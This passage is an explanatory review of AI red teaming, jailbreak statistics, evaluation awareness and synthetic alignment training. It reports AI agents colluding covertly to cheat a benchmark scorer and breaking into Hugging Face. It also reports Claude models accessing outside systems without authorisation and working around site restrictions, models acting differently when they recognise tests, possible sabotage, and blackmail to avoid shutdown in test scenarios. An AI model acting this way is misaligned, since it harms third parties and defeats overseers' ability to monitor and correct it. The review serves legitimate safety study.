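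Competition organisers paid less than $3 in prizes for each successful attack in 2025 and less than $5 in the later competition. Prizes came to around $86 per participant in both competitions, so most people must have worked for very little, whether for fun, for practice or in the hope of winning. The organisers also needed staff to write the scenarios, computing power and judging, which the prize figures don't include. Companies rarely publish such costs, and none of the six exercises that Feffer and Sinha examined had a complete cost figure. It is therefore impossible to say how many successful attacks a company could buy for the price of a week of a biologist's time, or which would prevent more harm.

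### How long safeguards hold out

A success rate depends on both the strength of the safeguards and the skill and patience of the testers. AISI also measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that overrides a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. For requests related to biological weapons, finding such a jailbreak took 40 times as long on the newer model. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

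*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the strength of safeguards varies a lot with the kind of harm, the company and the form of access. The safeguards on one model withstood about five hours of requests for help with biological misuse. The speaker credits targeted investment by companies, for example in extra training and in separate classifiers that screen conversations, rather than general improvement in the models. Developers can evidently make safeguards much stronger in an area they choose to protect, but the areas they neglect may stay weak.

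Five hours of work may deter a curious teenager but won't stop a determined group, and whoever finds a jailbreak can pass it on to people who would never have found it themselves. The 40-fold figure also covers only two models and one kind of request, so it isn't a reliable guide to the next model. Even so, it is some of the best evidence that red teaming and repair can work together, because the same kind of expert attack became much slower after companies worked on their defences.

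### The charge of security theater

The strongest criticism of red teaming is that it is "security theater", meaning that it makes people feel safe without making them much safer. A 2023 US executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, mentioned red teaming eight times. Feffer and Sinha objected that the order didn't say which risks red teams should look for, who should be on them or what should happen to their findings. Their charge of security theater rests on three claims, about scope, disclosure and follow-up.

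The term "red teaming" covers many kinds of test, so a company can pick one that its model is likely to pass and still truthfully call it red teaming. Feffer and Sinha surveyed 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaks, whose methods ranged from typing prompts by hand to attacking a model's training. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that hardly anyone would accept, such as leaks of private information.

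Disclosure is also limited. The public saw specific examples of the harmful behaviour from only three of the six published exercises. If a company doesn't say what its testers tried, readers can't tell whether the model handled a risk well or nobody tested for it.

Finally, nobody is required to fix the problems that red teaming finds. All six exercises turned up problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The companies often gave few details of what they had changed, so it was hard to know whether they had dealt with the problems. The faults that outside researchers reported mostly persisted. In one rare exception, OpenAI made changes after researchers showed that ChatGPT could reveal parts of its training data, but only once they had published their paper, 90 days after first telling the company. A company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend that it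 cancel a product, and outsiders who would recommend it usually cannot make the company do it.

If all three premises hold, a company can run a narrow test, say little about it and change nothing, while regulators and customers feel reassured. But Feffer and Sinha don't dismiss red teaming, because in all six exercises it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also acknowledge that companies may do more than they publish. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* similarly calls red teaming without a process for tracking and fixing faults "merely a performative exercise", but adds that an organisation need not address every risk its testers find.

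Developers can reply that red teaming has effects outsiders don't see, because its findings go into training and automated tests. Anthropic says that in its tests for national security and election risks, experts first probe the model freely, then settle on a standard way to test for the harm. A language model then turns their prompts into hundreds or thousands of variations, which the company can run in a fraction of the time. A few weeks of expert work can thus serve many later models. The 4,700 attacks from the 2025 competition also became a reusable test, which exposed weaknesses even in two models that had not been in the competition.

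This reply convincingly defends red teaming's usefulness, but it doesn't address the complaint about accountability. A customer who reads that a company has red teamed its model still can't tell whether the company used the findings to change its training data or did nothing with them.

The term "red teaming" still has no well-defined scope, although the best exercises now define their own precisely, down to the action that counts as a success. Disclosure has improved in places. The public competitions published attack success rates for each named model, which probably none of the companies would have volunteered. Most of the attacks remain private, for good reason, and most of the costs are also undisclosed.

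Developers still decide what to do about most of the faults that red teams find. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal safety tests can now stop a release, but the company was applying its own standards and could have set them lower. The European Union's AI Act imposes some duty to fix faults, because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and mitigate systemic risks. That duty covers very large-scale risks, however, and would probably not apply to a chatbot that gives one lonely user bad advice.

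### Harm done by testing

Red team testers may spend days reading violent or abusive text and thinking up ways to produce more of it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that this can cause psychological harm and make testers less productive. It gives no figures, and companies rarely include the strain on testers when they describe what a test required. Automated red teaming could spare people some of this work, but somebody still has to read a sample of the worst replies to check the automatic evaluator's judgments.

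In 2026, tests also harmed people who had never agreed to take part. Most of these tests measured how well AI agents performed tasks, and not all were red teaming in the strict sense of trying to make a model misbehave. They carry the same danger as red teaming, because in both cases developers may run a capable model with some of its safeguards switched off.

The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat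 the benchmark's automatic scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Some of them recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took no payment for the investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The transcripts, about 1,300 in all, were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. METR also says it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting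 investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also asked outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its own key findings.

The incident gave OpenAI the kind of information that a good red team provides, but Hugging Face was broken into in the process. The incident exposed a failure that few people would have thought to test for, and OpenAI built a new test from it. GPT-6 Astra later scored 0% on that test.

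Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, from January 2026. The company therefore widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

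In another test, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while measuring its hacking skills, as was standard in its tests at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

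Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers milder behaviour, some of it during staff's everyday use of Claude. In some cases, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. In others, it worked around restrictions to get data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

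Anthropic has since made its testing more cautious. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That protects people outside the company but makes the tests less realistic, because customers will run their agents on the live web. An agent that behaves well on a copy of a few hundred websites may still submit the wrong form on a real one.

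## What a red-team result proves

If a red team gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, and can do it again the next day, the team has proved that the model can give that answer. If the team tries 520 times and the chatbot always refuses, the team has a null result, meaning it saw no failure. The chatbot may be incapable of giving the answer, or it may give it once in every 1,000 attempts, or whenever someone uses a trick the team didn't think of. A null result only puts an upper limit on how often the failure happens under the conditions of the test.

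Finding a failure in a red-team test doesn't show how often it happens. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. AISI had switched off the filters against cyber misuse and given the models internet access, so 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often a customer's agent would act out of scope. When Anthropic finds a failure in an audit, it asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model behaves the same way outside the audit.

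### What 520 clean trials rule out

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of producing a failure, and that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the outcome of another. The chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

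(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 trials it gives 3/520, or 0.58%, while the exact calculation gives 0.57%, about one in 174. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

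*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model fails on none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. Products like ChatGPT have so many users that far lower rates matter. A model that fails once in 100,000 conversations will fail about 1,000 times in 100 million. A company would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to lower the upper bound to one in 100,000.

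The table, from Kaur's calculations, gives the chance that a model passes every trial despite having the failure rate on the left.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

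The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts would usually pass a test of that size.

### How far a clean result should change one's mind

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to assess whether a company's new model is safer than its old one, which the company can't determine from an upper bound. The ratio is the probability of the red-team result if the model is risky, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

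If the risky model fails 0.1% of the time and the acceptable one 0.05%, the probability of 520 clean trials is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%, for the risky model and 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77%, for the acceptable one. The likelihood ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. If the two were equally likely beforehand, 520 clean trials lower the probability that the model is the risky one only slightly, from 50% to 44%.

The same 520 prompts are much more informative about a common failure. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is about 0.07, and the chance that the model is the risky one falls from 50% to 7%. The risky model would have produced about five failures on average, so seeing none is surprising. With a failure rate of 0.1%, it would have produced only half a failure on average, and one would expect a clean result from either model.

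Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks work for common harms but not for rare ones, and that critics are wrong to dismiss them altogether. At a failure rate of 1%, a clean result on 458 prompts cuts the odds tenfold. At 1 in 10,000, the same cut takes 46,049 prompts. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials, though cheap automated testing may raise that limit. Within it, no clean result could even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000.

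How far a test should lower the odds that a system is unsafe depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, should want those odds to fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts without a failure at a failure rate of 1%, but 92,097 at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Kaur also calculates that, at a failure rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because the meaning of a failure count depends on how many failures to expect. At 1%, a single failure also favours the safer model, by nearly seven to one, since the riskier one would probably have failed more often. At 0.1%, a single failure favours the riskier model and is stronger evidence than a clean result, though it raises the odds of the riskier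 model only about 1.5 times.

### Why a sharper test beats a larger one

A good test is one that a risky model would probably fail and an acceptable model would probably pass. In Kaur's invented example, an expert's week-long attack would break 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the expert fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is risky fall ninefold. If risky models failed on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%, a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much.

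Now suppose another expert breaks 90% of risky models but also 85% of acceptable ones. Despite this expert's high attack success rate, five failed attacks in a row would be weaker evidence of safety than one failed attack by the first expert. The attack success rate alone can't distinguish the two experts.

To learn how well a test separates dangerous models from acceptable ones, a company has to try it on a model it knows to be dangerous, much as a laboratory checks a medical test on blood from infected patients. According to Kaur, companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. Companies also need to know how often the test wrongly flags an acceptable model, which is harder to find out because someone first has to decide which models are acceptable. Kaur measured neither rate for any real red team, so how well expert attacks tell the two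 kinds of model apart is an open question.

### When the trials aren't independent

All these calculations assume independent trials, but the trials in real tests often aren't independent. Test writers tend to produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. The upper bound from the rule of three then rises from just under 0.6% to roughly 2%.

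The same problem is more extreme when attacks adapt. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need a different expert who starts from scratch. Kaur thinks the most likely way for a company to misuse these formulas in its own favour is to count each message as a separate trial.

Published results rarely contain enough detail to correct for this. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful reply to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so readers can't calculate how often a user, who receives one reply at a time, would get a harmful one. In nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials.

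The prompts may also differ from what real users type. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. By two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. They may still resemble what real attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

### When attack success rates can be compared

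Companies and researchers often use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, argues that such a comparison requires both rates to estimate the same quantity and each to be a valid measurement of it. The paper gives the analogy of a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Nobody would take that study seriously, but the paper identifies similar mismatches in well-known research on jailbreaks.

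The most common mismatch is in the number of attempts. If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Two testers could therefore correctly report success rates of 1% and 63% for the same attack on the same model.

Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival method on only 31%. But they generated 392 replies per request with their own method and picked the most promising, and generated only one with the rival. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 requests to Llama 2, an older openly available model, without a jailbreak. They made each request 50 times, on a setting that makes replies unusually random, and for 83% of the requests at least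 one reply counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different way of judging success. Much of these jailbreaks' apparent success may come from repeated attempts.

An average success rate isn't enough to convert published results to a common number of attempts. If every request has the same 1% chance of working on each attempt, about 63% of requests will work at least once in 100 attempts. If one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average is also 1%, but still only 1% of requests will have worked after 100 attempts. Only results for each request show which case applies, and researchers rarely publish them.

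The second condition, validity, can fail when the test requests aren't clearly harmful. The study with the 17 jailbreaks used 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. It also reported that jailbreaks got GPT-4 to break OpenAI's rules on political activity more than 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly allowed. Answering those two worsens a model's safety score even though the rules allow it.

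### Errors by the judge

Most large tests rely on an automated judge, whose mistakes change the measured rate in a predictable way:

measured rate = (share of harmful replies caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both produce harmful replies half the time and a judge classifies about 80% of each model's replies correctly, yet the measured rates of harm are 46% and 60%. The judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second model, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The second model looks more dangerous only because the judge flags replies in its style more readily. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. Their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harm,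 but rarely made such mistakes with other models.

These errors matter more when the harm is rarer. If 0.1% of replies are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will report a rate of about 1.1%, more than ten times the true rate. Missed failures also weaken a null result. If the judge catches only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after 520 clean trials doubles, from 0.57% to about 1.15%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and each kind of attack.

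### From a harmful reply to a capable wrongdoer

A harmful reply may still be of little use to a criminal. The instructions may be wrong, or easy to find online, or impossible to follow without years of laboratory experience. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring harmful capability uplift, meaning how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what existing tools such as web search already allow. They express it as a ratio:

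uplift = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

An AI's effect can be measured as the ratio of people's results with it to their results without it, so a ratio of 1 means that the AI made no difference. One design has three groups: people with ordinary tools, people who also have the AI, and the AI working alone. The last group shows whether the people contribute anything or just pass on the model's answer. Red teaming usually doesn't make these comparisons, because the exercise ends once harmful text appears and rarely includes people working without the model.

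The few public studies of uplift, given here as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, have mixed results. OpenAI gave 100 people, in groups of 25, research tasks related to creating a biological threat and found a ratio of 1.15. In another study, 15 teams planned biological attacks, and those with AI did slightly worse, with a ratio of 0.94. Neither result was statistically significant. Anthropic reported a significant ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. It reported 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same kind of task, but a later report gave 1.5 for that model, which was not significant. All these models are more than a year old, and current ones may well give more help.

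A finding of "no significant uplift" is another null result, and small studies can miss real uplift. In one of Anthropic's studies, each group had eight people. If none of eight unaided people completes a task, the 95% upper bound on their true success rate is 31%. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. They give a fivefold uplift as an example. That threshold seems too high for the worst harms. Doubling the number of people who could make a dangerous virus would be alarming, and a study designed to detect a fivefold effect could easily miss it.

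The ratio also doesn't show how likely people were to succeed without the AI. It equals 2 whether the AI raises their chance of success from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use safer substitute tasks, such as designing a way to make a harmless protein. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute if it explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which could leave almost three-quarters unexplained.

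Developers have had to decide on safeguards without good measurements. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Uplift measures only misuse, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages a distressed user to self-harm or an agent that deletes someone's files.

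### From behaviour in tests to behaviour in use

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The score was the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Developers have since released more capable models, which may score higher still.

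These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they notice during a task. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's own traffic. Li and colleagues found that the models rated transcripts written by Claude as more realistic than others, and the difference was large enough to change which model appeared best at spotting tests.

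Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. Researchers study this by steering models, which means altering their internal activity while they run to strengthen or weaken their awareness of being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) found that steering significantly affected safety behaviour, but the effect differed between models. When Anthropic used steering to weaken Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness, the model in some cases became more likely to take misaligned actions, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, notes that one of the internal features Anthropic suppressed corresponded to "fake or suspicious content". Suppressing it might make a model less wary in general, so the experiment doesn't perfectly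 isolate the effect of awareness.

Other evidence suggests smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes two experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. Awareness of being tested evidently distorts some results, but nobody can yet say how much it inflates a given safety score.

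The simplest way to check whether a model has noticed a test is to read its reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but this misses a lot because a model may respond to a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six openly available models. In all six, the models' internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones with better than chance accuracy, yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. The difference in style remained after they removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning.

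Frequent mentions of being tested are a warning sign, however. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on an advanced Anthropic model because the model's frequent remarks about being tested made the results unreliable. Such remarks can also become more common during training. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* reports that they roughly doubled between two versions of an openly available model that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning.

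A model that recognizes a test may behave better, but Li and colleagues point out that it may also behave badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also links compliance with harmful requests to whether a model thinks the test is about its capabilities. A developer therefore can't correct a safety score for test awareness by simply subtracting a few points.

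Rare and deliberate misbehaviour is the hardest kind to rule out. UK AISI tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants and found no confirmed instances. But it warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. The rule of three doesn't apply to such a model, because its failures don't occur at random. Even a thousand clean trials in which the model expected to be caught would be almost no evidence of how it would behave when it didn't expect to be caught.

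Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need to examine a model's internals as well as its replies. Apollo evaluates models for a living and would benefit from such access, but the results on unspoken awareness support its case. Another approach is to make tests look like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model before release. During replay, the model identified the conversation as a test about as often as it did in real use, but in traditional tests the rate was different. Replay predicted the new rate of misbehaviour better than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 kinds whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold. It also predicted better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all four cases where OpenAI could compare them.

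Those are small numbers, and outsiders can't easily repeat the exercise because they don't have the conversations. Sheahan and Carroll explore public chats as a substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). Replay can also miss rare failures. If a model fails once in every 100,000 conversations on average, there is a 37% chance that replaying 100,000 conversations will produce no failures.

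## Synthetic training data: what it changes and where it fails

Red teaming can reveal that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but developers still have to retrain it, and they increasingly do so with text written by AI models. In one experiment at Anthropic, training a model on about two million words of AI-written conversations almost eliminated blackmail and sabotage in its tests. Other experiments suggest that such gains can disappear with further training and may not hold when a model has real tools and a difficult task.

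### Why developers have AI write training text

Scale is the most obvious reason. Anthropic's conversations totaled 3 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. A person writing 3,000 good words a day would need about 750 working days to produce that much text, while a model would need far less time.

AI-written text can also cover situations that rarely occur. Few real conversations show an AI agent discovering that its operators plan to shut it down, so a developer who wants examples of a good response has to invent them. Using AI-written text also spares workers some of the strain of reading abusive requests and rating the replies.

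The approach goes back to Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They gave a model a short list of principles, which they called a constitution. The model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the less harmful one. These choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness in reinforcement learning, though people still rated how helpful the answers were.

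### Six steps from a constitution to a data set

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, the model handles a company's email, and the messages show that a man named Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools to act with. In an unfamiliar role, the model seems to have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story about an AI and continued it the way such stories usually go. When the researchers gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude, its misalignment rate went up. (The misalignment rate is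 the share of test scenarios in which a model acts against its developer's intended standards of conduct.)

Their best remedy was a set of conversations they call "difficult advice", which they produced in six steps:

1. They divide Anthropic's current constitution, a description of how Claude should behave, into smaller sections.
2. For each section, they generate situations in which a user needs help with a hard problem, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
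3. Claude drafts the user's message.
4. Claude reviews the draft, with some guidance on quality, and improves it.
5. Claude answers the message under a temporary instruction that encourages replies in line with the constitution.
6. Claude rereads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

In these conversations the user faces the dilemma, typically because they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and Claude only gives advice. The blackmail scenario is a reasonable held-out test, meaning one unlike anything in the training data, because Claude itself faces the dilemma and can act.

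The researchers also tested the process with individual steps left out. The misalignment rate was about 1% with all six steps, 2% without step 4 (a difference within the margin of error), and 19% without step 6, in which Claude rewrites the answers. The untrained model's rate was 22%, so training on conversations about ethical dilemmas reduced misalignment only slightly when Claude had not rewritten the answers.

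### Correct behaviour and good reasons

Before training on advice, Kutasov and colleagues trained on scenarios that closely resembled the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved properly and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

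They then gave the model a temporary instruction for writing the example answers, telling it, for instance, to admit uncertainty about the right course and to oppose deception. They deleted the instruction before training so that Sonnet 4 would learn to answer this way without it. In one of the resulting answers, the assistant could have altered data to win an unfair comparison with another system. It refused because this would be falsifying records, called the comparison flawed and planned to object through proper channels. In answers written without the instruction, the assistant also refused, but usually with less reasoning about ethics.

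| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of these data | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct behaviour with good reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The rates are averages over three scenarios, in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on a set of test-like scenarios 28 times as large.

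The comparison was controlled, and the researchers got similar results when they repeated part of it with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the training data very probably caused the improvement. It is less certain that the good reasons in the data caused it, because a temporary instruction can also change an answer's length, tone and general care, and the rewriting in step 6 could improve an answer in several ways at once.

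### Documents and stories

Synthetic document training is a less direct method that trains a model on articles, reports and stories about AI systems. Some papers call it alignment midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% is much higher than Sonnet 4's 22%, partly because this model had received only a little conversational training and partly because the 65% figure measures blackmail alone. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Many showed an AI coping with ordinary difficult conversations, setting healthy boundaries or managing self-criticism. The researchers don't know whether this psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would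 have worked as well.

Documents that explain the principle behind good behaviour may help because examples alone rarely show which principle that is. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

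Li and colleagues then applied the method to scenarios in which an email agent discovers that the company may replace it. They wrote a specification that explains, among other things, why fear of termination can undermine good judgement, and trained two openly available models on documents about it. This training, combined with fine-tuning on conversations, cut the average misalignment rate from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for the other. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

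The specification directly addressed self-preservation, the temptation in these scenarios, so the test presented a familiar theme in a new form. In one of the models, the documents' advantage also shrank when the researchers used far more conversations. At up to 80,000 examples, fine-tuning with written-out reasoning brought the misalignment rate close to zero with or without the documents. Documents may sometimes reduce the number of ordinary examples needed to reach the same result.

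In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier still, while pretraining small models from scratch. To 500 billion tokens of web text, they added documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the total. They asked the models what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The models chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for models trained without the added documents. On questions drawn from a textbook, for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

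Documents about badly behaved AI systems raised the 45% to 51% but left the 40% unchanged. The good documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Adding them only near the end of pretraining produced most of the benefit, so a developer could try the method on an existing model. But the models were tested on choosing the better of two described actions, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and they weren't capable enough to act as agents.

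### Training to the test

All of these figures are test results. They indicate less harm in use only if the good behaviour extends beyond the situations in the training data, survives later training and holds when the model works on a hard task with real tools. The model that writes the data also has to produce good examples.

A model can score well on a misalignment test and still misbehave elsewhere, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic trained only two Claude products, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios built to resemble the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, which weren't trained on those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder for developers to detect without substantially reducing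 it.

This objection also applies to the difficult-advice conversations, though less strongly. The researchers tried many versions of their data sets and used the scores on the three scenarios to choose between them, so some of the improvement may be specific to those scenarios. However, they also ran an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, and the model trained on the advice conversations had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of both models trained on test-like scenarios.

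Outside Anthropic, the evidence that documents help in new situations is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a trial of Tice and colleagues' documents on a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training.

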